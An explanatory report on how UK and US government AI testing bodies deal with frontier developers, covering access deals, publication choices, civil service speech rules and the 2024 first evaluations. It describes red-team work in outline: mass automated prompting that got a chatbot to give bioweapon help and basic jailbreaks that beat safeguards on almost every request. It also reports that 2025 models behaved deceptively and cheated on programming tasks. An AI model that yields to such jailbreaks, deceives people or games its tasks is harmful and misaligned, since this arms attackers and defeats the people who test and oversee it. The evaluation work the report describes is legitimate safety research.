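# How government AI safety bodies publicly relate to the companies whose models they evaluate

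## Who tests the models, and on what terms

Government AI safety bodies are public organisations that test the most capable AI models, mostly for abilities that could help someone do serious harm and for weaknesses in the protections against misuse. Most of the public record comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI, or "the UK institute") and a unit of the US Commerce Department ("the US centre"), which has had three names in under three years. Both mainly test models from frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Neither can require a developer to provide a model, but the EU AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models under the EU AI Act, does have legal powers.

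The UK institute and the US centre rely on developers' permission to test models before release. If they publish something unflattering about a developer, they will still want early access to its next model. Their governments also want investment from these companies and software for public services.

### From Bletchley to two testing bodies

Until late 2023, developers largely judged for themselves whether their models were safe to release. That November, the UK hosted an AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where leaders from ten countries and the European Union met ten companies on the second day, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the chair's statement from that session, records their agreement that governments had a role in testing new models for national security, safety and societal risks, both before and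 after release. The UK government's press release presented this as a move away from relying on companies alone to judge safety. Rishi Sunak, the prime minister who hosted the summit, later told the New York Times that "Companies can't be left to mark their own homework," in a report carried by The Indian Express as *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*.

The other motive was to avoid more surprises from AI. In the foreword to the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the responsible minister called the release of ChatGPT a "Sputnik moment" and admitted that its speed had surprised people. According to the government's *AI Safety Institute* overview, the new institute's first mission was to minimise such surprises for the UK and humanity.

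The Bletchley statement was softer than the line about companies marking their own homework suggests. It left developers responsible for testing and fixing their models, and it did not require any company to submit a model for testing. Governments planned to share test results with other countries where that was safe and appropriate. They did not promise to share them with the public, although the stated purpose of the exercise was public trust. Much of the later argument about what testing bodies publish stems from the lack of that promise.

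### The UK institute

The UK launched its body at the summit as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The institute was originally part of the science department. In July 2026 a new prime minister, Andy Burnham, split that department's work among other departments, and the institute moved to the Cabinet Office, the department that serves the prime minister (Cabinet Office, *Machinery of Government changes*, 2026).

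The AI Security Institute's stated job is to give governments a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI. By its own description from before the move, it tests leading models before and after release, briefs ministers and officials, and researches ways to reduce the risks. Its subjects range from cyberattacks to whether a model could evade human control. The institute reported funding of £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. Several of its senior people came from the companies it tests. Jade Leung, then its chief technology officer, had led the governance team at OpenAI, and its chief scientist and research director had between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Their background is one reason developers take the institute's findings seriously, and it also means that evaluators and developers often know each other.

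From the start, the institute said it was not a regulator. techUK (2024), the trade association for British technology companies, summarised for its members the institute's early account of its methods. An evaluation would serve as an early warning but would not certify a system as safe or unsafe, and the developer would still decide whether to release it.

### The US centre

The Biden administration set up the US AI Safety Institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency for measurement science and technical standards. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. FedScoop described the change as a turn away from "safety" in *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*. The body had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super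 Intelligence (CAISSI) by 12 October 2026, when CNA published *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*.

CAISI, the American centre, does work that overlaps with that of the UK institute. It tests American developers' models under voluntary agreements, assesses foreign models and in theory coordinates other federal agencies on AI risks. No statute sets out these duties, as Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* points out, so an administration can enlarge, shrink or ignore the centre without going to Congress. A bill before the House of Representatives would change that. The centre also lacks a permanent director. Two directors started and left in 2026, and the head of NIST now fills in.

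The two bodies differ most in funding, though published comparisons disagree about the size of the gap. The Associated Press, in *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), put the US centre's budget at about one-eighth of the UK institute's. Transformer reported that the UK institute had "almost six times" the centre's funding and more than three times its staff.

Most of the disagreement comes from what each outlet counted on the American side. The Associated Press used the yearly allocation of $10 million. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* gives the same figure for fiscal 2026 and each of the two years before. Transformer added half of a $10 million loan, spread over two years, from the Technology Modernization Fund, a federal fund for upgrading government technology, for a total of $15 million. At the exchange rate in the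 New York Times report, £66 million is about $88 million, or 5.9 times Transformer's figure and 8.8 times the allocation alone. "One-eighth" therefore slightly overstates the US centre's relative funding even on the narrower count, though the Associated Press did not give the British sum it used.

The loan, which Transformer did not identify, may be the $10 million that the General Services Administration, the federal government's purchasing agency, announced for the institute in *Technology Modernization Fund announces investments in nuclear safety and AI governance* (2024). Some sources give larger British figures, such as the £360 million in the New York Times report, but these appear to be totals over several years. The ratio may soon shift again. *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, in The Straits Times, reports that the British government promised its institute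 a further £120 million in October 2026, with no stated period for spending it.

### How an evaluation runs

A pre-deployment evaluation tests a model before the public can use it. Both bodies have described parts of the process, and one of the UK institute's researchers has described others. The rough outline below combines these accounts.

Testing starts with an agreement between the government body and the developer. Access is voluntary, so the developer can legally refuse it. The US body announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026. The AI Security Institute announced a partnership with Microsoft the same day, covering tests of dangerous capabilities and of safeguards. Developers have the most influence at this stage, because a body that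 never receives a model has nothing to report. Ministers also influence the terms. NIST wrote that it had renegotiated the earlier partnerships to fit directives from the commerce secretary and the administration's AI Action Plan.

The developer then supplies a model. A finished product comes with safeguards, meaning the training, filters and monitoring that should stop it from giving harmful help. Evaluators need a version without these safeguards to find the worst the model could do, and the version customers will get to test whether the safeguards hold. According to NIST, developers "frequently" supply the US centre with models whose safeguards they have weakened or removed. The developer's choice of version and delivery date also limits what evaluators can later claim, since three days with an early version would support a much weaker statement than a month with the final one. The American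 agreements also allow testing in classified settings. Results from there start out secret, so an official would have to clear them before anyone could publish them.

The UK government's *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* describes two of the institute's methods. A human uplift evaluation measures how much a model helps a person with a harmful task, compared with existing tools such as internet search. An agent evaluation examines models that can plan over many steps and use other software with little supervision. Another method is red-teaming, or trying to make a system fail or misbehave. The New York Times watched four of the institute's experts ask a chatbot about making a biological weapon. When it refused, they sent it thousands of automated prompts until it complied. The newspaper agreed not to name the model, for safety reasons. The same team needed about six hours to get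 hacking advice from OpenAI's newest chatbot.

The developer and ministers appear to have little say over this stage. According to techUK, the institute keeps the details of its methods confidential so that nobody can game the tests. This also means that outsiders cannot easily check the results.

The findings go to the developer privately. "They try to fix it, report something back to us," Xander Davies, who leads the institute's red team, told the New York Times. Withholding a flaw from the public until the developer has had time to repair it is called coordinated disclosure, and security researchers have long worked this way with software companies. Evaluators do this because a published method for getting past a safeguard is useful to attackers for as long as it works. But it gives the developer much of the control over timing. A company that repairs a flaw quickly can expect the public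 to learn of the flaw and the repair together. If the repair is slow, or no repair exists, the evaluators must choose between staying quiet and publishing something that could help an attacker. The developer also sees the findings before the public does, so it can dispute them or ask that details be left out.

The developer decides separately whether to release the model, though a government can still intervene by other means. In June 2026 the US government blocked Anthropic's most advanced models for nearly three weeks on national security grounds, as NDTV reported in *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months*. The US centre seems to have tested one of them days earlier, but Transformer judged that the centre's evaluations had little influence on the outcome.

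The last step is publication, which happens only sometimes. The UK institute undertook to publish selected results, leaving out proprietary, sensitive or national security information. The exception for proprietary information deserves particular attention, because the developer usually knows best what counts as its trade secret. Publication can still be quick, as when the institute released its findings on Mythos, an Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities, six days after Anthropic announced it. The US centre had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, including some of models the public had not seen, and most of its findings have never become public.

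Ministers have the most influence at this last step, and they can use it for or against publication. On 29 November 2026 the UK institute's two directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, wrote to Burnham about the growing risks. The next day he told a parliamentary committee their conclusions and asked the institute to publish the letter, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* quotes the directors as finding "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems. The public could read this because the prime minister wanted the letter published. In Washington, by contrast, the administration stopped the US centre from publishing its model assessments in June 2026, a month after the Commerce Department had removed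 the announcement of the new testing agreements from its website.

### What the agreements are known to say

Very little is public about the confidentiality and publication terms between these bodies and developers. In its May 2026 notice, NIST said the American agreements were for testing before and after release, research, sharing information and "driving voluntary product improvements". It did not publish the agreements or say whether a developer may review, delay or veto a report. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, understood the notice to mean that the 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI were among those the centre had renegotiated, but nobody has publicly explained which clauses changed. The UK institute has announced partnerships and described its general policy on publication, but it does not appear to have released the terms on which individual developers give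 it access.

When a testing body says nothing about a model, an outsider cannot tell whether a contract forbade it, a minister objected, the evaluators held back to protect their relationship with the developer, or there was nothing worth reporting. For example, Transformer noticed that the system cards for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and for Anthropic's Mythos and Fable, the documents in which developers report a model's tests and known risks, list several vulnerabilities that the UK institute found and none from the US centre. The American evaluators may have found less, they may have reported in confidence, or the developers may have credited only the body that wanted credit.

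### Governments that test companies and court them

The British government signed memoranda of understanding with Anthropic in February 2025 and with OpenAI in July 2025. Such memoranda record intentions and are not normally legally binding. Both covered using the companies' models in public services, and the one with OpenAI also covered possible investment in British data centres. The government was therefore seeking business from both companies while its own institute was looking for weaknesses in their models.

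The reorganisation of July 2026 brought the two jobs closer together. It moved the institute to the Cabinet Office, along with responsibility for AI strategy and for the use of AI across the public sector. A new AI Taskforce at the centre of government is meant to unlock AI's benefits for growth, and in September the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) announced that Leung would be both the institute's vice-chair and the taskforce's security adviser. According to UA.News' *UK announces £600 million to counter AI threats*, a second-hand account of a Channel NewsAsia report, the package that promised the institute its extra £120 million also included a biosecurity laboratory, to which OpenAI and Anthropic would contribute up to £200 million in credits for using their models.

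The US centre tests AI companies' models but also has to stay on good terms with the companies, because NIST's notice of May 2026 named it industry's "primary point of contact" in the federal government for testing, joint research and best practice on commercial AI. The centre also helps the GSA assess models that federal agencies might buy, so its opinion could affect sales. The Commerce Department, which oversees the centre, openly promotes the industry. Its National AI Center in San Francisco exists to help American AI companies export and to connect them with federal customers, as its technology chief explained in MeriTalk's *Commerce Positions National AI Center as Gateway for Federal AI Adoption*. According to Transformer, some members of Congress have discussed moving the testers to another department, partly because Commerce's mission of economic growth could conflict with safety.

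This gives ministers a reason to want quiet, though that claim needs testing case by case. It does not prove that either body has softened a finding. Closeness to power also has a benefit. Transformer credits the UK institute's ties to Downing Street and the intelligence services for much of its influence, and some people told the Associated Press that bringing the US centre nearer the White House might win it more attention and money. A testing body far from ministers might speak more freely but find that nobody acts on what it says.

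### The forms that public comment takes

Evaluators' findings reach the public in several forms, and the form often determines who decided the final wording. A passage in a system card and a report on the UK institute's website may describe the same week of testing, but the developer publishes the first and the institute the second. The right-hand column below lists who could influence each form, which is not evidence that they did so in any given case.

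| Form | What the public sees | Who else can shape it |
|---|---|---|
| The body's own report | Results for a named model, such as the UK institute's on the hacking abilities of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 | The developer, through access and its claims of confidentiality; ministers |
| Joint report | Findings of two governments' bodies on the same model | The developer and both governments |
| Passage in a system card | A short account of outside testing inside the company's own document | The developer, which publishes it |
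| Aggregate report | Trends across many models, without their names | Ministers; any single developer has less at stake |
| Incident notice | An account of something that went wrong during testing | The developer and anyone the incident harmed |
| Press statement | News of an agreement or a finding, usually brief | Ministers and press offices |
| Evidence to a legislature | Answers on the record, sometimes to hostile questions | Legislators, who choose the questions; ministers |
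| Published letter to a minister | Advice first written for government | The minister who receives it |
| A researcher's own post or interview | One person's account of the work, often the most concrete | The employer, through its rules on staff speech |

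## What officials and researchers may say

Researchers at the UK institute are civil servants, so the ordinary civil service rules apply when they give interviews or write blog posts about their work. Most of those rules exist to stop officials from contradicting ministers or taking sides in party politics. They weren't written with AI evaluators in mind, so it takes some interpretation to apply them to a scientist who has just broken a company's safeguards. The American rules deal with scientists more directly, but American law also makes it a crime for an official to reveal a company's secrets.

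### The Civil Service Code

The main British text is *The Civil Service code*, which is based on a 2010 act of Parliament and forms part of every civil servant's contract. Civil servants need a minister's authorisation for any contact with the media. They may not disclose official information without authority, even after they leave. But they must also handle information "as openly as possible within the legal framework".

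The Code's impartiality requirement is mostly about party politics, but it also bars civil servants from favouring or disadvantaging any particular person or interest without good reason. A frontier developer is surely such an interest. An evaluator who reports that a named model gave hacking advice after six hours of attack has evidence for the statement, and the Code also forbids officials to ignore inconvenient facts. An evaluator who called one developer less trustworthy than another would need good evidence about both, and the criticised company could more easily complain of bias. The Code does not treat scientific findings separately, but in practice officials can meet its requirements much more easily when they report a measurement than when they give an opinion.

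If a manager tells an evaluator to misdescribe a result, the evaluator can complain to someone else in the management chain or to an officer the department has nominated for the purpose, and then to the Civil Service Commission, an independent regulator. The department must not penalise anyone for raising the concern. If the complaint does not resolve the matter and the evaluator still cannot carry out the instruction, the Code requires them to resign. Whistleblowing law may protect some disclosures, but this procedure does not give researchers the right to publish.

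Two other laws help clarify what confidentiality covers. The Official Secrets Act 1989 criminalises some damaging disclosures about security, defence and international relations, which matters for an institute that works with intelligence agencies. For a company's commercial information, the Freedom of Information Act 2000 is a useful guide. It exempts information given to the government in confidence if releasing it would be a breach of confidence that someone could sue over. It also exempts trade secrets and information whose release is likely to harm commercial interests, unless the public interest in disclosure is greater. These exemptions would probably cover a filter design that a developer showed the institute in private. If the institute itself found a way past the filter, that would be harder to call the developer's secret, though an access agreement could cover both.

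### Posts, interviews and elections

The Civil Service Management Code, which sets terms of employment, also requires officials to clear in advance any material for public discussion that "draws on official information or experience", according to a minister's July 2025 answer to Parliament, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Civil Servants* (2025). For an AI evaluator, this covers nearly everything worth saying about the job, including both test results and opinions about a company.

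Officials have slightly more freedom on personal accounts. Under the Cabinet Office's *Social media guidance for civil servants* (2014), they may post in their own time, but they should not comment on government policy without authorisation, and they should avoid politically controversial subjects, personal attacks and offensive remarks about individuals or groups. These rules would normally allow a post explaining a published evaluation, but not one mocking a chief executive. Officials can be dismissed for posting inappropriate content.

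In the weeks before an election, civil servants also have to avoid official activity that could affect the vote, or seem to, and departments often postpone announcements. The Cabinet Office's *Election guidance for civil servants* includes separate documents for the elections of May 2025 and May 2026. The rules limit the timing and publicity of an announcement more than its scientific content. They did not stop the institute from publishing a technical report on a named model, Anthropic's Mythos, in the weeks before the 2026 vote.

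A stricter rule appeared in 2025, when the prime minister's communications team told officials not to speak at events with a question-and-answer session or where journalists were likely to attend. White and Thomas objected on behalf of the Institute for Government, a think tank, in *The government should not ban public servants from speaking in public*. They accepted that ministers should be the main public voice of government, but argued that the instruction made ministers the only voice, even at dry technical meetings where an official would know the detail and the minister would not. They also argued that it would give an advantage to people with private access to officials. This second point applies well to AI testing, where developers see the findings in private and outsiders depend on what evaluators say in public. Chaytor (2025) reported in *Good policymaking requires open dialogue*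 that science organisations were worried too.

The British government made some concessions. *Think tank welcomes 'relaxation' of rules on civil servants speaking in public* (Markson, 2025) reports that the cabinet secretary confirmed that "scientific and medical experts" could continue their public and media engagements. A minister then wrote that officials could take part in events for their sector, though they might need further approval if journalists were likely to attend. The confirmation for experts is the clearest case in these British rules of scientists being treated differently from other officials. But the exception depends on who is speaking, and it does not settle whether a scientist may go beyond a finding and criticise a company.

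It is also unclear whether everyone at the UK institute counts as a scientific expert. A machine-learning researcher presumably does, but a policy adviser who works on the same report may not. An answer in Parallel Parliament's *Civil Servants* (2026) shows that ministers still had not finished the updated guidance in March 2026. By June, the cabinet secretary also wanted to refresh the Civil Service Code, according to another answer on Parallel Parliament.

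### Evidence to Parliament

An evaluator cannot speak freely at a hearing before a select committee, a group of members of Parliament who scrutinise a subject or department. Under the Cabinet Office's *Giving Evidence to Select Committees* (2014), known as the Osmotherly Rules after the official who first drafted them, civil servants give evidence on behalf of their ministers and under their direction. They should keep to facts and explanation as far as possible, and should not offer personal views on government policy or reveal what they advised. If members press them further, they should say that the question is one for the minister.

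The restriction on opinion covers government policy, not companies. An institute researcher could tell a committee that a model's safeguards had failed, explain the test and say how confident the team was, but a minister would have to say whether the government should have made the developer delay the model. The rules don't specifically cover questions that fall between these, such as "Do you trust this company?" An official who answered one would still be speaking for the minister, and so would have good reason to be careful.

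The guidance also encourages some openness. Officials should not withhold anything from a committee that they would have to release under the Freedom of Information Act, and departments must not discipline them for the evidence they give. But ministers should have the chance to clear written evidence, so they may have cleared the letter that the institute's director later sent to Parliament about models withheld from the institute. A minister can also propose a different witness from the one a committee asks for.

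Parliament has never endorsed these rules, as Vize notes in Civil Service World. They are the government's own account of how its officials should behave. A committee can formally order an official to attend, but the official must still follow ministerial instructions and the Civil Service Code. Former officials do not represent a minister, but the guidance still expects them to follow the Code when they describe their time in government.

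### The American rules

Staff at the US centre answer to the Commerce Department. Its 2008 order on public communications separates science from policy more clearly than any of the British texts. One category covers communications about basic or applied research of the kind that scientists ordinarily publish. It excludes any that contain proprietary, classified or legally restricted information, or that also deal with policy, budgets or management. A measurement of how well a model finds software flaws could therefore qualify, but probably not if it included a paragraph on whether the government should buy the model. An opinion on how a company behaves fits the category badly unless it follows directly from the research.

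NIST, the US centre's parent agency, has a scientific integrity policy that follows a White House memorandum of December 2010. Under that memorandum, federal scientists may speak to the press and public about their official work after coordinating with their supervisor and the public affairs office. Public affairs staff may not tell them to alter a finding. These rules protect statements about the science much more than an employee's views on a developer's honesty or on government policy. In May 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to rewrite their integrity policies and to use the January 2021 versions in the meantime, so the details may have changed.

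Federal ethics rules on speaking and writing bar employees from using non-public information for private gain and from suggesting that the government endorses their private opinions. With some exceptions, employees also may not accept outside payment for talks or articles about their official duties, even if what they say is accurate. They can still write about AI and AI companies in a personal capacity if they follow these rules and protect confidential information.

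The Trade Secrets Act is the harshest of the four. A federal employee who discloses a company's trade secrets, or confidential details of its processes and operations, without legal authority can face a fine, up to a year in prison and removal from the job. The act makes no exception for science, so an evaluator could not publish a protected detail simply because it was true and relevant to safety. A statement such as "the safeguards failed in our test" carries less risk than a description of how the developer built them. An evaluator who is unsure whether a detail is protected has a strong personal reason to leave it out.

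None of these rules requires the centre to publish anything. A scientist may be free to discuss a finding accurately while the administration decides not to publish a report, as happened in Washington in June 2026.

### Geoffrey Irving in three settings

Geoffrey Irving's public statements are a useful test of the British rules because he made them when he joined the UK institute, while he was its chief scientist, and when he was about to leave. He had led research teams at OpenAI and DeepMind before joining in April 2024.

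Irving's first account, *Why I joined AISI*, appeared on the institute's own website, so somebody there presumably approved it. He wrote that progress on safety was too slow for the pace of AI, and that every existing technical approach still had to pass important milestones before anyone could rely on it. He thought most people at the companies meant well but that "market forces mean that there is constant pressure to prioritise speed over caution." He was also relieved to be doing work he was confident was good overall, since safety research inside a company can speed up AI as well as make it safer. This is fairly pointed criticism for a former OpenAI and DeepMind researcher to put on a government website, though it concerns the companies' incentives and does not single out any company.

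He went further in a March 2026 podcast interview, Cognitive Revolution's *Situational Awareness in Government, with UK AISI Chief Scientist Geoffrey Irving*. (The published transcript is machine-made, so his exact wording is less certain than the substance.) Irving said developers typically plan to control much stronger models with practical safety measures and heavy monitoring for now, and then have AI systems do the research that finds something better. He thought this plan had "various flaws". The methods might all fail for the same underlying reason, because developers train away the bad behaviour they can detect and are left with whatever their methods miss. Even if the plan worked, nobody could be confident of that until afterwards. But he did not predict failure, and he thought people who were sure that practical methods would fail were overconfident.

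He also criticised how the world had responded to warning signs. During 2025, he said, models from all developers had behaved deceptively or cheated on programming tasks, and people had mostly reacted by continuing to train stronger models while also working on defences. He did not think the world was on track to take deploying models as seriously as one might imagine.

When he discussed named frontier developers, he mostly described cooperation. He said the institute had worked with Anthropic and OpenAI over the summer and found a series of jailbreaks, or ways of getting a model past its safeguards. Both companies could use the results to improve the classifiers, or automatic filters, that protect their models. The institute had got past a model's safeguards every time it tested them, but this was taking longer where a developer had made a real effort. He thought the voluntary system for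 access was working "decently well" and that developers were still following "many" of their commitments. He did not say which commitments they had stopped following, or which developers, if any, had cooperated less. He came closest to complaining when he said that limited testing time was always something of a pain point.

He was blunter about some companies outside that group. He mentioned that the mathematical proof system made by Harmonic, an AI start-up, had just failed on a problem he gave it. He also thought companies of this kind lacked a clear enough idea of which part of the safety problem they could solve. He evidently did not think that being a civil servant prevented him from criticising a named company. He was talking about a product he had tried himself and a field he knows well, and Harmonic does not appear to be one of the companies the institute depends on for early access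 to frontier models. That may explain the difference in tone, or he may simply have had stronger opinions about theorem proving.

Irving declined several questions and gave different reasons:

- He would not put a number on the chance of catastrophe, because he preferred "to not give numbers to things as a civil servant".
- He would not describe the institute's access to models in detail, partly because talks with developers were still going on. He also declined to say how much time it gets for testing.
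- Some of the institute's detailed modelling of how people could lose control of AI was not public.
- He did not know what the government's national security partners would want him to say about criminal use of AI.
- American politics and cooperation with China were too sensitive.

An outsider would like to know more about these five subjects, and he tied only the first to his status as a civil servant. The second is the most relevant to relations with developers. An official in the middle of a negotiation has an obvious reason not to describe it on a podcast, even without a secrecy clause or an instruction from a minister. Nothing he said suggests that someone had stopped him from speaking.

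### Serving and former staff

In May 2026 Irving announced that he was leaving the institute, for family reasons, to start a nonprofit research organisation in the San Francisco Bay Area. His essay *Reflections on AISI*, published on his own website, was sharpest about safety work inside AI companies. He wrote that cultural preferences and "a dose of groupthink" kept that work within a fairly narrow range of strategies, and that it was "not at all clear" that those strategies would be enough. He admitted that his own thinking had the same limits when he left DeepMind. OpenAI and Anthropic were the only developers whose current safety work he discussed by name, and he praised both for deploying monitors that check what their AI systems have done. No developer had such a defence when the institute began studying this kind of control.

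The essay he wrote as he was leaving uses the word "groupthink", which is stronger than anything in the essay he wrote on joining. His departure may not explain the stronger language, because he was at least as critical of the companies' methods in the podcast, which he recorded while still in the job. He also had not quite left when he wrote the later essay, and he planned to stay on as an adviser. His case therefore offers little evidence about how people speak once they are fully outside government.

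After leaving government, an official no longer speaks for a minister and is much freer to call a developer reckless, as long as no official information is involved. But the duty not to disclose official information continues, and the best evidence about a developer may be an unpublished test or a private conversation. A former evaluator may therefore have to give an opinion without the reason for it. Readers then have to decide how much to trust someone who cannot show the evidence, which helps the company being criticised.

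### What the institute's staff told the press

Current staff can discuss specific failures when they have permission. The New York Times profile of May 2026, which the Malaysian newspaper The Star reprinted, quoted several of them on the record and identified serious past safety gaps in products from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Xander Davies, the red-team leader, described the relationship with the companies as practical and rather friendly. "They actually strengthen their system with us," he said. His colleagues mostly talked about the technology in general. Jade Leung worried that governments were too slow to keep up with it, and Adam Beaumont, then the interim director, was concerned about how well it mimics human behaviour.

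None of the staff quoted in the profile criticised a developer's motives or its decision to release a model. The bluntest remark about companies came from the politician Rishi Sunak. The rules may explain this, since they leave more room for an authorised account of a test than for a judgement on a company. Another possible explanation is that staff like working with the companies' engineers and think that fixing flaws quietly does some good. A newspaper profile is not enough evidence to distinguish between these explanations, and the reporters chose which quotations to print.

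According to the same article, the institute keeps much of its research private, sharing it only with certain government agencies and companies. Its researchers also do not receive information about how developers train their top models. So even a very frank evaluator could say more about how a model behaves under attack than about how the company made it or whether its managers ignored a warning.

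### Moving between developers and government

Irving's move from AI companies to the institute is fairly typical of its senior staff. Someone who has trained frontier models knows where to look for weaknesses and can tell when a company's explanation does not make sense. Such people are hard to hire. According to the profile, staff below the senior leadership can earn up to £145,000 a year, and many had turned down packages worth millions at AI companies. Some called their time in government a "tour of duty", which suggests they did not expect to stay.

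Evaluators may go easy on a company in which they own shares or where they would like to work next. *Declaration and management of outside interests in the Civil Service* requires immediate steps to remedy any actual conflict and forbids officials to use what they learn at work for private benefit. Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair and an early investor in Anthropic, sold his stake after he joined. He called the decision "expensive". Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023, and by the time of the profile its valuation looked likely to reach $900 billion. A sale like this removes the financial interest but doesn't affect friendships or habits of thought, and a declaration of shareholdings would not reveal the groupthink that Irving described.

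The Business Appointment Rules require some civil servants to seek approval before taking an outside job, and senior staff remain subject to them for two years after leaving. Approval can come with conditions, such as a waiting period or a ban on lobbying the government. The rules restrict employment more than speech, so they do not stop a former official from publishing an opinion about a developer, and they do not distinguish findings from opinions. They can matter a great deal to an evaluator who joins a company after seeing its competitors' confidential information. The Civil Service Commission now applies the rules to senior officials, and its *Business Appointment Rules* (2026) records that its head sent ministers her third quarterly update on them in July 2026.

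The most public recent dispute over such a move involved a different government body, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds ambitious research. Its chair, Matt Clifford, took a job with Anthropic in September 2026. Liam Byrne, who chairs the Business and Trade Committee, called the job "a global lobbying role" in a letter of 7 September, *Resignation of Matt Clifford as Chair of ARIA* (2026). The government had reportedly decided at first that Clifford could do both jobs. Anthropic responded to the concern about a conflict by saying that he would take no part in ARIA business involving the company, under an arrangement with the business department, but he then resigned from ARIA.

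Byrne asked when Clifford had told ministers about the job, what the arrangement contained and how the department had assessed the conflict before agreeing. He also asked whether the government would publish its assessments and review its rules on moves between senior public posts and large technology companies. He gave the department four days to answer.

Clifford had an earlier link to the UK institute. He was one of the prime minister's two representatives for the 2023 Bletchley summit and vice-chair of the advisory board of the Frontier AI Taskforce, which became the institute. ARIA does not test frontier models for the government, and Byrne's letter does not mention the institute or suggest that Clifford influenced any evaluation. The affair is evidence of how the British government handled a conflict of interest involving a developer, but it is not evidence that the institute's findings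 about Anthropic were biased.

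## The first published evaluations, 2024

The UK institute published its first technical results on 20 May 2024, the day before an AI summit in Seoul. It had to decide for the first time how much to tell the public about a developer's product, and it chose not to name any of the five models it had tested. The AI Security Institute's *Advanced AI evaluations at AISI* refers to them only as Red, Purple, Green, Blue and Yellow. The models were far weaker than those of late 2026, and their scores are no guide to what current systems can do.

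### What the institute tested

The institute tested five large language models that the public could already use, so this was not pre-deployment testing. The cyber tests were "capture the flag" challenges, in which a model has to solve a security puzzle to find a hidden piece of text. The institute used 83 public challenges for high-school students, 12 for university students and 10 private ones. The best models solved more than half of the school-level set but made little progress on the university-level one. They did about as well on the private challenges, which suggests they had not just memorised published answers.

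The institute also asked the models more than 600 private questions on chemistry and biology. Most did about as well as human experts, who had web search and up to an hour for each question. This comparison is less solid than it sounds, because only two experts answered each basic biology question and only three answered each one on advanced chemistry. The automated grader also disagreed fairly often with human graders about which answers were partly right. (On a measure of agreement that corrects for chance, it scored 0.52 with the humans, who scored 0.8 with each other.)

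Three of the models also tried software tasks on their own. Purple and Blue completed 20 to 40% of the tasks that would take a human engineer less than an hour, and none of those that could take more than four hours.

The safeguards results were the most awkward for developers. When the institute asked four of the models for harmful information without a jailbreak, most of them usually refused, although Green complied with up to 28% of one set of questions. When the institute used fairly basic jailbreaks and tried each question five times, all four models complied at least once with almost every request. The models answered harmless questions on similar subjects about as accurately when jailbroken, so the jailbreaks probably didn't make the harmful answers useless.

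### What the colours hid

The institute did not explain in its post why it had left out the names, but it said it had given each developer detailed findings on its own model. Computer Weekly's *UK AI Safety Institute to open San Francisco branch* reports that the institute also declined to say publicly which companies' models it had tested.

Michelle Donelan, then the science secretary, had defended similar secrecy a month earlier. She told the House of Commons on 17 April that she could not say which models the institute was testing because this was "highly commercially sensitive information", according to Parallel Parliament's *Oral Answers to Questions Debate* (2024). She was answering a question about unreleased models, for which the argument is fairly strong, since a company may not want competitors to know that a new model exists or what it can do. The argument is much weaker for a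 model that anyone can use, because a competitor could open an account and try the same kinds of attack.

The institute may also have wanted to avoid embarrassing companies while it was asking them for early access to their next models. The timing is consistent with that motive, but there is no public evidence that any developer asked for anonymity.

The colours let readers follow one model from test to test. Green, for example, complied most readily with direct harmful requests, did slightly worse than the experts on science questions and completed less than 10% of the short software tasks. But a business that used one of these models could not find out whether it was Green, and no outsider could check whether Green's developer later fixed the problem. The institute did not say how many companies had made the five models, so two of the colours could have belonged to the same developer. The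 results also omit Yellow from the safeguards tests and both Red and Yellow from the software tasks.

The institute had said only that the four models came from major labs, so journalists had to write about the industry in general. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Chatbots Highly Vulnerable to Jailbreaks, UK Researchers Find* described the models as among "the most used" chatbots.

### Were developers giving early access?

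While the institute was testing these public models, politicians and journalists were asking whether it could get access to unreleased ones. Accounts differ on what companies had promised at Bletchley. *Safety first?*, an analysis by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, lists Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic as having committed to give the safety institute access to their latest models before release. Matt Clifford, the prime minister's representative for the summit, told a parliamentary committee that nine developers, including Meta, had agreed to work with governments on pre-deployment testing for the most extreme risks.

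By February 2024, Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Meta wanted to know how long the institute's tests would take and what would happen if it found a risk, according to The Verge Today's *AI developers want the UK to move faster in testing AI models*. This source, a copy of a short item about a Financial Times report, gives the companies' position only in outline. It also reports that the institute already had access to some unreleased models, such as Google's Gemini Ultra.

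Greg Clark, who chaired the Commons science committee, asked Donelan in April whether the institute had received the models that developers were about to release, and whether developers had made changes when the institute requested them. She answered that the institute was testing models before and after deployment, in line with the Bletchley agreement, but would not name the models. Two days later, Politico reported that only Google DeepMind had allowed pre-release testing, and that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had yet to do so.

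When the AI Security Institute published its May results, its chair, Ian Hogarth, wrote in the *Fourth progress report* (2024) that his team had tested one frontier model before its release and had seen "real engagement from the leading companies in the field". He promised to share more later. His account is consistent with Politico's report. Even if Google DeepMind was the only company that had provided an unreleased model, the others might have been engaging by negotiating terms.

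Clark's committee was not satisfied. In the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2024), published on 28 May, its members wrote that the reported lack of access would undermine the institute's mission "if true". They asked the government to reveal:

- which models the institute had tested before release, how it had tested them and what it had found;
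- what changes developers had made as a result, and whether any had refused to make changes;
- which models the institute had failed to get, and why.

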